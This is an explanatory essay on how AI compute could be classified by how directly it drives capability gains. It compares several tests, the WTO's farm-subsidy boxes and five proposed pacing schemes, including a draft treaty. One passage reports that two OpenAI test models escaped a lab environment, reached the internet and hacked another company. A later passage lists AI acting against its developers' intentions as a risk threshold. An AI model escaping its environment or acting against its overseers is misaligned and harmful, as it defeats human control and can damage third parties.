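# Classifying AI compute and deployments by how directly they contribute to capability gains

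## What AI compute is used for and why anyone would sort it

Companies that build AI run very large numbers of specialised chips, and "compute" refers to both the chips and the calculations they perform. Companies use some of their compute to make new models that can do more than the old ones, some to answer customers' questions about things like tax forms, and some to test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Several 2026 proposals would restrict the compute that makes models more capable and leave the rest unrestricted. Anyone who writes such a rule, or audits a company under it, has to classify compute by how directly it contributes to capability, meaning what a model can do as measured by benchmarks, task performance or a combined index. This is difficult because a single data centre may be used for all of these purposes, often on the same chips and sometimes with the same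 operations.

### Chips, FLOP and chip-hours

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally a product for drawing images on screens, or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for neural networks. Both do enormous quantities of simple arithmetic in parallel. One addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts is a floating-point operation, and FLOP is the unit in which people count the computation behind a model. A chip-hour is something different: one chip occupied for one hour, however much or little it gets done. A short formula connects the two:

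FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu use utilisation to convert FLOP into money. They put the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and assume that the main phase of training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of it. At 25 per cent, one H800 performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, and 10,000 of them running for thirty days perform about 6.4 × 10²⁴. Experiments achieve lower utilisation because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and engineers stop to debug. A limit on chip-hours therefore restricts exploratory research more than a limit on FLOP does. For fleets of mixed chips, analysts often convert everything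 into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak speed.

People interested in regulating AI were looking at compute well before 2026. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a government can detect a large cluster of chips, measure its computing power and deny someone access to it, and that very few companies make the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, since anyone who holds a copy can make another. The paper lists several things a government might do by influencing who gets compute, including changing the overall pace of AI progress and favouring beneficial kinds of development.

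### From the first experiment to the working model

A company that sets out to build a new language model starts with experiments. Researchers train many small models, each with some change to the design, the mix of data or the training method, and compare the results to learn which changes are worth using at full size. Hardly anyone will ever use these small models, but the experiments produce a recipe that gets more capability out of each FLOP, which the company can reuse for later models.

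Companies prepare training data before the main training run. Staff collect and clean text from the web, and companies increasingly use an existing model to write more examples, called synthetic data. Generating this data is inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. The chips do the same work when they serve a customer, but here the outputs are used for training.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the chips process billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network, to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs further work to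 be a good assistant.

Post-training does that work. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of code. A person or an automatic checker scores the rollouts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Generating rollouts is inference, so a good part of what is called training consists of the same operation that serves customers. Post-training makes the model better at reasoning, following instructions and completing long tasks. A company's final training run is the pre-training and post-training that produce a model it then releases or uses.

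The company then deploys the model. External deployment means running it for customers or the public. This compute produces answers and revenue, and developers also improve the system by studying how people use it. Internal deployment means running the model inside the company that built it, where its output may help build the next model, for example as code for a training run or analysis of an experiment. In a podcast essay for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI says its agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do about three days of work for every day a human researcher works. Using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems is usually called automated AI R&D.

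Reasoning models work through long intermediate steps before they answer, and extra compute during inference can improve the answer without changing the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra inference compute, whereas earlier ones came largely from larger models and more initial training. A rule that assumes training builds capability and inference only uses it will therefore misclassify a good deal of compute.

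### Why one limit will not do

The simplest rule, a cap on all AI compute or a ban on new data centres, would affect many people who have nothing to do with the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting chips sold, and estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of what was then in operation. The rest went to smaller language-model companies, to the recommender systems that choose what appears in a social media feed, and to models for biology, robotics, sound and video. The paper presents these figures as tentative, but the conclusion would hold even if they were considerably off.

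Inside a frontier company (one that builds the most capable models), the same cap would stop a customer-service assistant, a model for reading medical scans and an experiment on keeping AI systems under control as readily as the next big training run. It might not even stop the training run, because a company with a fixed total of compute can serve fewer customers without cutting its research. The think tank IFP similarly says the proposed ban on AI data centres would slow AI research and also block new computing resources for solving other problems. Slowing the growth of capability doesn't require restricting all these uses. As Rodriguez notes, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today.

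A ceiling on the compute that goes into any single model is more selective, and one can say fairly precisely what it covers, but it covers too little. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took between about a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending at the three companies for which they could make an estimate. R&D compute is everything a developer spends on making new models, and most of it went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Researchers also find better training methods through this work. Rodriguez compares a ceiling on training compute to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. A ceiling on single runs still allows the research that leads to such efficiency gains.

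Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. In the model, delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is a simulation result, and the group itself favours caps on R&D compute. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low, but even a delay several times longer would be small compared with the six weeks for which the run was held back.

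### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that nobody can say exactly how much this would accelerate progress, and that development might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

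The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of people who had signed the letter on its first day. By mid-August, Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that OpenAI had disclosed only the week before that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

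The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet, and they did not say exactly what would slow down. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. IFP, which takes the letter's concerns seriously, also finds it vague and asks which AI R&D activities "pacing" should cover. These might be activities that go above a certain speed or those that aim at particular capabilities. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on the ChinaTalk podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause".

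The word "pause" does not specify which uses of compute would stop. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends the idea that one company might stop first, and allows for two versions. The company could halt only its frontier training runs, or it could also halt all small-scale research aimed at capability. If Denain and Wu's proportions hold for such a company, most of its research compute could be halted under the second version but not the first.

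The letter's one clue is the phrase "automated AI development", which suggests models doing research inside the company and the experiments they run. A cap on all compute restricts that activity along with everything else, while a ceiling on single runs leaves it mostly unrestricted. Anyone who wants to pace that activity specifically must first identify it among a company's other workloads.

### The case for restricting nothing

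Some people have serious reasons for thinking that no class of AI compute should face restrictions. One is that slower progress would delay AI's benefits. Amodei (2026), who signed the letter, describes these benefits himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, each year of delay would lead to deaths that could have been prevented. Sorting compute reduces this harm without removing it. A hospital keeps its current model, and perhaps gets more use out of it, but waits longer for a better one.

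The second reason is China. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes the former official, David Sacks, who puts the American lead at six to nine months and says that "every month counts". A careful classification doesn't address this concern, because the compute it would restrict is the compute that maintains the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not train on the outputs of American models or adopt methods that American companies have already proved. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article concludes that if inputs such as compute were restricted, the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably still be ahead. Lifland, who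 wants a much longer slowdown than such a lead allows, thinks that an agreement with China is likely to be necessary. China's reaction was not encouraging. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

The third is uncertainty about the risk. IFP found good evidence that AI is doing more and more of the work of AI research, but much less evidence that this is making capability grow faster. Anthropic's measurements suggested a steeper trend with its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Full automation might only sustain the current trend. Critics also question the companies' motives. The Next Web reported their arguments that the companies could simply stop if they were worried, and that established firms like rules that keep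 newcomers out.

The uncertainty is a stronger argument against imposing restrictions today than against preparing them. IFP draws the same conclusion. It proposes to work out in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and at what threshold, and to act only if a company crosses that threshold. This plan still requires a classification before anyone knows whether it will ever come into force.

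### Four uses for a classification

One use of a classification is to limit how much compute a company may devote to a given class of workload. Every borderline case then matters, because misclassifying a workload either stops work that should continue or allows work that should stop.

Classification can also set taxes. A government might charge for each chip-hour of capability research and charge nothing for customer service. A company that values the research enough can pay the tax and continue, so a sorting mistake costs money but doesn't halt any work. But a company can save the difference between the two rates by declaring its research as customer service.

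Disclosure is less demanding, because putting a workload in the wrong category does little harm. IFP would like companies to publish how their compute divides among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, R&D other than training, and commercial inference, though it advises against making this a legal requirement. If every company defined these categories differently, nobody could compare the figures or add them up.

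Finally, a classification can guide where the compute freed by a limit or a tax goes. The two destinations IFP names are wider use of existing capabilities, through inference and new applications, and research that makes AI safer or society more resilient. This requires defining the permitted classes as carefully as the restricted ones. If "safety research" includes work that also makes models more capable, some of the freed compute will go back to increasing capabilities.

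## Choosing a test for what contributes to capability

A rule of this kind needs a test for whether a computing job counts as contributing to capability. Proposals for slowing AI use four tests, often without naming them. They classify a job by what the chips are doing, why someone started it, where its results end up, or how much slower capability would grow without it. The four tests give the same result for a frontier pre-training run but different results for much of the other work in a company's data centres, so the choice of test largely determines how much compute a rule restricts.

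### Operation, purpose and destination

Under the operation test, compute counts if it is part of a training step, meaning one that updates a model's weights. All other compute, including all inference, does not count. The test is attractive because it depends only on what the machine is doing, which an auditor can establish without knowing anyone's plans.

However, companies now gain considerable capability from computation that doesn't update a model's weights. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind policy writers gave the example of phi-4, a language model whose developers used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write training text. Generating that text was entirely inference, and it took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, an unusually high share. The article also cites Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic connected an existing model to external tools and databases.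 This made the model a far more capable coding assistant without additional training compute.

The purpose test counts compute if whoever ordered the job meant it to make a model more capable. The evidence comes from budgets, planning documents and interviews. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* contains a rule of this type, under which an international project would have a monopoly on training runs that exceed a FLOP threshold and also aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train very large models for cancer screening. Forethought accepts that nobody may be able to specify the prohibited capabilities precisely, and compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works without a complete list of frauds.

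The comparison is fair for flagrant cases, but a researcher who had two reasons for running an experiment may honestly not know which mattered. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative set of proposals from August 2026, expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and adds that a regulator will know much less about that research than the company does.

Under the destination test, an auditor counts compute if the weights, data, code or findings it produces go into a later model or the research behind one. This covers the synthetic data that the operation test misses. A regulator can also change which compute counts by preventing outputs from reaching later models or research. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, so that the outputs of compute spent on customers stay with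 customers.

One difficulty is that a company can store a year of outputs and later decide to train on them, so the auditor must then reclassify compute that the company has already used. Another is that some contributions are indirect. For example, an assistant that fills in a researcher's travel claims saves an hour that the researcher then spends on research. Nearly everything inside an AI company counts unless the test has a cut-off, such as requiring the output itself to enter a training set, a codebase or an experiment.

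### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test comes closest to what a policy of slowing AI is for. It gives each use of compute a size instead of a yes or no. Let C(t) be the level of some capability index at time t, and let C₋ᵤ(t) be the level the index would have reached if use u had not taken place. The contribution of u is the delay D for which

C₋ᵤ(t + D) = C(t)

Dividing D by the FLOP that u used gives the delay per unit of compute, which can vary enormously. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. The additional reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Together with longer thinking when answering, it raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 48 to 77 per cent. Epoch AI thinks that the same compute used for further pre-training would barely have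 changed the score. A test that counts every FLOP equally would not distinguish between these two kinds of training.

Anyone applying the test must also specify what happens to the freed chips. The delay is longer if they stand idle than if the company moves them to other research, and a limit on one class of work will normally lead the company to move some of them. The measured contributions also can't be added together to get the total gain. Reasoning training depends on a strong pre-trained model, so removing either one removes most of the gain, and their two shares sum to more than 100%.

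Even within a single pool of compute, how much a given amount contributes to capability depends on how much has already been removed. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute. If, for illustration, each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its compute loses log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step. If it then gives up four-fifths of what remains, it loses another 0.7 of a step, more than twice as much as before, even though the second cut involves fewer chips.

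The larger problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the job, and people also disagree about which index to use. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that this measure showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. An auditor using perplexity would have found that reasoning training contributed almost nothing during the years when it contributed most. A broader index avoids that mistake, but estimates of D will remain rough, and they are better suited to setting limits and tax rates than to classifying individual jobs.

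### Calero's counting rule

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) wants governments to be able to cap and tax a company's R&D compute, which requires defining what counts as R&D. He mentions two awkward cases, generating synthetic data and using AI internally for something like finance. His general principle is that a use counts as R&D if it is "compute or API spend that is controlled by the company" and its "outputs benefit R&D in some way".

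API spend is money paid to use another company's model over the internet. If it were excluded, a developer could use a rival's model to generate training data and report no compute of its own. The rest is a destination test that applies only to compute the company controls. Without that condition, a company might have to count the compute behind every published university experiment its researchers learned from.

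However, "controlled" can mean two things. When a customer uses a coding assistant, the company runs the chips and chooses the model, while the customer chooses the task. If control means running the chips, the whole session counts as R&D once the company trains on the record of it, but if it means choosing the task, the session never counts, however useful the record is. Anyone writing the principle into law would have to choose one meaning, though the choice would matter much less if training on customer data were banned.

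The words "in some way" are a bigger weakness, because they set no minimum. A finance agent that spends one per cent of its time on the research budget benefits R&D in some way, but the rule doesn't specify whether all, one per cent or none of its compute counts. Calero presents this as a principle for edge cases that are hard to foresee. It leans towards counting too much, which is probably the safer mistake when companies have a reason to count too little. The rule would still need a minimum or a method of dividing the compute of shared jobs.

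Calero would measure R&D in FLOP added up over all activities, including failed runs. The principle alone would exclude a run that crashes and teaches nobody anything, because it has no output that could benefit R&D. Counting such runs is still sensible, because otherwise companies would have a reason to report disappointing experiments as failures, and auditors would have to judge how much a researcher had learned from each one.

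### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six jobs. Capability here means the capability of general-purpose models, and the counterfactual column compares each job with leaving the chips idle.

| Job | Operation | Purpose | Destination | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run for a new frontier model | Counts | Counts | Counts | Large |
| Reinforcement-learning rollout | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts | Large |
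| Agent writing training code | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts | Depends on what is holding research up |
| Interpretability experiment | Usually doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if the findings change training | Probably small, hard to predict |
| Paid coding use, logs kept | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if the company trains on the logs | Probably small per FLOP |
| Protein-structure model | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless its methods carry over | Close to zero |

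Even for the pre-training run, the size of the contribution depends on the alternative it is compared with. A company that cancelled all such runs would have no new base models. But in the simulation that Lifland cites, postponing one run delayed progress by only days, because the other research continued.

Auditors disagree about the rollout because they classify different units of compute. An auditor who classifies each calculation separately will treat generating the attempts as inference and count only the later weight updates, while one who classifies the whole reinforcement-learning job will count both. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A rule that classified each calculation separately would therefore have missed much of the fastest-growing part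 of training.

The July letter is about automated AI development, so the agent is the case that matters most for it, yet the operation test leaves all of the agent's work unrestricted. A customer's agent might be writing almost identical code in the same building, so the two differ only in who wants the code and what they will do with it. How much the agent speeds up research is a separate question. It may help a great deal where engineers' time is scarce, but writing the next experiment faster gains little if experiments that are already written are waiting for chips.

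Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to explain how it produces its outputs. They usually do this for safety, so their work passes the purpose test, but what they learn can also help train stronger models. In one option the AI Futures Project considers, auditors would verify that the compute goes to safety research and also estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. This adds a counterfactual test to the purpose test and makes the auditors' work much harder.

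The paid coding session produces code for the customer and a log that the company keeps. If the company trains on the log, the destination test counts all of the session's compute as R&D, because the whole session produced the log. Much of the compute a company uses to serve customers could become R&D in this way because the company decided to store its logs. The counterfactual contribution is probably much smaller than this classification suggests, since many logs are useless for training and the company could have generated similar material itself.

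The operation test is too broad for the protein model. Developers train the model as they would any neural network, so the test counts it, but it predicts the shapes of molecules and does nothing to speed up AI research. Calero uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, as an example of a useful application that causes little risk. The purpose test clears such a model only if the rule specifies which capability it covers, because developers do train a protein model to be more capable at working with proteins. Under Forethought's rule, the model would be unrestricted at any size unless it was meant for something like engineering pathogens.

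On these results, the destination test is the best default for a company's accounts, provided it has a cut-off for remote benefits. The operation test is a good backup because a company would find it harder to pass off a large training run as something else, which is why Calero adds a cap on individual training runs to the cap on R&D. Companies can assert a purpose too easily for it to decide ordinary cases, but purpose matters when a regulator has to judge whether a misclassification was deliberate.

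### From most to least direct

The tests also suggest an order. One can rank uses by the number of steps between a calculation and a more capable general-purpose model:

1. Updating the weights of such a model.
2. Producing what the updates consume, such as rollouts and their scores or synthetic data.
3. Running experiments to find better training methods, and running agents that write the code or analyse the results.
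4. Serving customers and later training on the logs.
5. Testing models and doing safety research, when the findings may change how the company trains.
6. Using AI inside the company for other work, such as finance.
7. Serving customers without training on the logs, which contributes revenue.

Customer logs and safety research could reasonably swap places, depending on what a company does with each. The protein model belongs at the bottom of the list, or off it. Extra computation while a model answers a question is harder to place. It directly improves what the system can do, but the improvement lasts only for that answer unless the company trains on it.

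The work that contributes most directly to capability doesn't necessarily use the most compute. According to Denain and Wu's figures, most R&D compute spending goes to work that is further from the finished model than the final training run is.

### How the WTO sorts farm subsidies

Trade negotiators have dealt with a similar problem for more than thirty years. Some government support for farmers leads them to grow more than they otherwise would, at the expense of farmers in other countries. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Agriculture sorts support by how closely it is tied to production. AI regulators can use the agreement as a comparison, but it isn't a template for AI rules.

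The classes are called boxes and take their colours from traffic lights (WTO, 2004). Support that distorts production and trade falls into the amber box, with some exceptions, and is subject to limits. *Taking Stock and Looking Forward on Domestic Support under the WTO Agreement on Agriculture* (Brink and Orden, 2020) describes how these limits work. Some members have a ceiling on their total amber support. Support does not count towards the ceiling if it is below 5 per cent of the value of production for developed countries, 10 per cent for developing countries or 8.5 per cent for China and Kazakhstan. For members without a ceiling, these percentages are the limits.

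The blue box contains direct payments under programmes that limit production. A government must base them on fixed areas and yields, on no more than 85 per cent of a base level of production, or on a fixed number of animals. *Definitions of Terms Used in this Briefing Room*, a US Department of Agriculture glossary, describes the blue box as a temporary stage between amber and green. Brink and Orden instead trace it to an agreement between the European Union and the United States to exempt the programmes each already had. Blue payments can still encourage production more than minimally, and they have no limit.

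Green-box support has no limit either. Annex 2 of the Agreement lays down a fundamental requirement, that the measures have "no, or at most minimal, trade-distorting effects or effects on production". The support must come from a publicly funded programme, without transfers from consumers, and must not have the effect of supporting prices. Further criteria apply to each kind of policy. For decoupled income support, meaning payments whose amount does not depend on how much the farmer produces, there are five:

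- Clearly defined criteria determine who is eligible, such as income, status as a producer or landowner, use of inputs, or production in a defined and fixed base period.
- The amount does not depend on the type or volume of anything the farmer produces after the base period.
- It does not depend on domestic or international prices for that later production.
- It does not depend on the factors of production, such as land or labour, that the farmer uses after the base period.
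- The farmer does not have to produce anything to receive the payment.

The fundamental requirement is about a payment's effects, much like a counterfactual test, and is far harder to check than the five criteria, which are about the payment's form. The Agreement joins the two with the word "accordingly", and Brink and Orden show that this leaves it unclear whether meeting the criteria is enough in law or a government must also show that the effect is minimal. A WTO panel discussed the question in a dispute over American cotton subsidies but did not decide it. An AI rule with a counterfactual aim and destination criteria would be ambiguous in the same way unless its drafters said which prevails when a job meets every criterion but still speeds up capability gains.

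The US Congressional Research Service's *Agriculture in the WTO* offers a partial answer. It sets out a series of questions for classifying a farm programme, starting with whether it fits the green box and then whether it fits the blue box. A programme within the agreed spending limits may still face a challenge if it distorts markets and harms other WTO members.

The WTO's assignment of subsidies to boxes would transfer badly to AI. Public spending on agricultural research is in the green box, although it raises yields. According to Brink and Orden, the implied reason is that such research does not distort individual farmers' incentives. The WTO's negotiators wanted to remove distortions and had no objection to progress in farming. A policy of pacing AI targets progress itself, so it would have to put research in the most restricted class.

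### Support that raises output anyway

Even decoupled payments, which don't depend on how much a farmer grows, can affect production. They make farmers wealthier, and farmers may use the money to buy machinery or to stay in farming when others would leave. They also make a bad year easier to survive, so farmers can take more risk, for instance by planting more of a crop whose price is uncertain. Agricultural economists call these the wealth and insurance effects. Farmers also have a reason to plant more now if they think the government will one day move the base period forward.

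According to the WTO briefing, developing countries in particular made a version of this argument in the negotiations. They held that individual green-box programmes might look harmless, but that the very large sums involved affected wealth and income enough to distort production. Other members replied that green-box measures meet the requirement of minimal distortion. That reply is weak, because the critics were disputing whether measures that satisfy the criteria have minimal effects. The briefing does not estimate the size of the effect. A dollar of decoupled support very probably raises output less than a dollar of support paid per tonne produced.

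Customer revenue supports AI research in a comparable way. Serving a customer needn't improve any model, but the income pays for chips and researchers. Calero acknowledges a feedback loop between revenue, investment and R&D, and notes that a tax on deployment would slow capability gains indirectly by weakening that loop. Deployment also has a comparable effect on risk. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will proceed in increments, deploying products to gauge the returns before they commit more money. Paying customers therefore give investors evidence about returns, which makes the next data centre a safer investment.

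Customer revenue is less decoupled than a green-box payment in one respect. The farmer's payment depends on a fixed period in the past, but an AI company's income depends partly on how good its current model is, and a company that stops improving may lose customers to one that keeps improving. Selling access to a model gives the company both the means and a reason to build a better one.

Counting compute as capability research because it earns money would be a mistake, since nearly all commercial use would then be restricted. Whether revenue can expand research depends more on the form of the limit. A fixed cap on R&D compute stops a company from using revenue to buy more research compute, though it can still spend the money on better researchers or data. A tax only makes that compute more expensive. If a rule limits research to a fixed share of a company's compute, every new data centre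 that customers pay for also increases the research allowed.

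## Choosing the classes and limits: the schemes proposed

A regulator can use a test for capability work to identify which compute to count, but someone still has to decide which classes to set up and how much compute to allow in each. Five published schemes do this differently. The AI Futures Project and Felipe Calero would limit compute across a whole company. Forethought starts from individual training runs, as does a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. IFP would restrict nothing until automated AI R&D crosses an agreed risk threshold.

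MIRI's plan is the only one with a full legal text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI Futures Project put its proposals together within a week, and Forethought describes its note as work in progress.

| Scheme | Limits | Enforcement | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
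| AI Futures Project | At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving about 5% for capability research | Auditors inside the companies, backed by the US government | Serving existing models to customers |
| Calero | Yearly cap on R&D compute, a rising tax below it, a cap on single runs, and a separate tax on deploying powerful models | A government body that can adjust the levels | R&D at small companies, deployment of weaker models |
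| IFP | None now; risk thresholds for automated AI R&D, then incentives to move resources elsewhere | US government, using guidelines written in advance | Everything below the thresholds |
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; a ban on some research | An international agency, with US and Chinese intelligence services | Running existing models, training below 10²² FLOP |
| Forethought | An international project alone may do large runs aimed at dangerous abilities | The international project | Large runs with other aims, and all smaller runs |

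### Limits on a whole company

The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of a company's compute, with 70 and 25 per cent as example figures. A company could meet part of the safety requirement by donating compute to non-profits. Everything else it does would have to fit into the remaining 5 per cent, so an agent in the finance department would compete with training runs for chips.

This limit is severe because leading companies, according to IFP, now use more compute to develop new models than to serve the public. A company that uses 60 per cent of its compute for development would face a twelvefold cut if that share fell to 5 per cent. The AI Futures Project would start the safety floor at around 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capability work, and raise it once that compute seemed to be going mainly to safety research. The government would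 also measure how fast capability was growing and adjust both floors.

As a stopgap, the group proposes an external-inference floor of 100 per cent. Any chip that isn't serving a customer would stand idle, which amounts to a pause. The rule is easy to state and needs little preparation, because nobody has to divide research into classes. But it has loopholes. A company that sees the rule coming could generate a large stock of training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep making inference cheaper while the rule is in force. Safety research on the company's own chips would also stop unless the rule exempted it. The group would like such an exemption but expects it to be complicated, since auditors would again have to tell safety research from capability research.

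Calero uses absolute amounts but doesn't propose figures. Suppose a company may use 100 units of R&D compute a year, the tax starts at 40 units and its rate rises from there, and no single training run may exceed 15. A start-up using 10 units pays nothing. A frontier company using 90 pays the highest rate on its last few units and has only 10 left. The limit on single runs is there to stop it from saving its allowance for one enormous run. That limit also takes effect sooner than the annual cap and the tax, because less research today mostly means weaker training methods in later years.

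Calero would let a company raise its R&D cap by producing an approved safety case, an evidence-backed argument that it can manage faster capability growth. Safety work would then give the company more compute for research, whereas under the AI Futures Project's floors it takes up compute that the company might prefer to use for something else.

Calero's deployment tax addresses another problem, job losses, which depend on how widely people use AI as well as on how capable it is. The rate would rise with the model's capability, because he assumes that more powerful systems replace workers while weaker ones mostly help them. He isn't sure of this. If job losses turned out to follow the amount of use, he would tax all use at one rate, and if they didn't appear, he would drop the tax. The rate also has a practical ceiling, because customers facing a high tax can switch to open-weight models,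 which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

### Limits on training runs

The MIRI plan would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a low limit by current standards. At 25 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips would reach it in less than five days. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Developers could no longer train models with this much compute, but people could keep using existing copies.

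In the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article IV* requires developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency, with their training code, before starting them. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend the deadline. Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, and *Article II* counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Otherwise a company could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP to an existing frontier model in a single run.

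Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 25 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s need about eight years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but only a month to perform 10²². Unmonitored chips could therefore carry out runs that the treaty requires developers to report, but hardly any that it forbids. *Article VII* adds that if inspectors can't establish that a set of chips isn't being used for prohibited work, the operator must switch the chips off. This is the harshest rule for unclassifiable compute in any of the five schemes.

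The treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. A single invention can have a larger effect. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, is thought to have cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. *Article VIII* therefore covers better methods for creating frontier models, training methods for consumer hardware, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and improvements in AI chips. The agency would sort this research into a controlled class, which it monitors, and a banned class. However, the treaty's definition of the restricted methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting.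 A developer could still build better tools around an old model, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

Exceptions require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council. The text mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the council could allow some runs for these purposes to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

Forethought's rule covers only large runs aimed at dangerous abilities and exempts useful applications from the start. One version would require a licence for every large run, and the licensee would have to be trusted, accept oversight and agree not to pursue meaningful improvements in automating AI R&D. The other version would require no licence but make it illegal to produce a large model that meaningfully improves such automation. Forethought considers the licence more restrictive and the prohibition riskier. Since only a handful of companies can afford runs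 of this size, it thinks the international project could audit each company periodically and place supervisors inside it. Governments would also support helpful abilities, such as forecasting and policy analysis, through grants, prizes and promises to buy.

A reader of the note asked where the clear line would be for AI that can do AI research. This is a serious problem, because a model that is good at programming is useful for AI research whatever its developer intended, and programming is among the main things AI companies sell. A strict reading would prohibit a company's best commercial product, while a loose one would permit the model most likely to speed up its research. Forethought itself worries that outsiders could fine-tune a permitted model until it had prohibited abilities. The rule also misses small experiments, as any limit on single runs does. The idea works better for a protein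 model or a cancer-screening system than for a general-purpose language model.

### A limit that waits for evidence

IFP's plan contains no percentages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Department of Commerce, would write the risk thresholds into guidelines now. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to wider use of AI or to safety and resilience work. IFP doesn't think the present situation justifies this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of their report, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't certain pacing would do more good than harm.

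IFP gives examples of possible thresholds. One is a rate of improvement, such as how much each new model gains on reasoning benchmarks. Others are events in which an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, designs and makes an effective biological weapon with cheap commercial equipment, or causes a certain amount of harm by acting against its developers' intentions.

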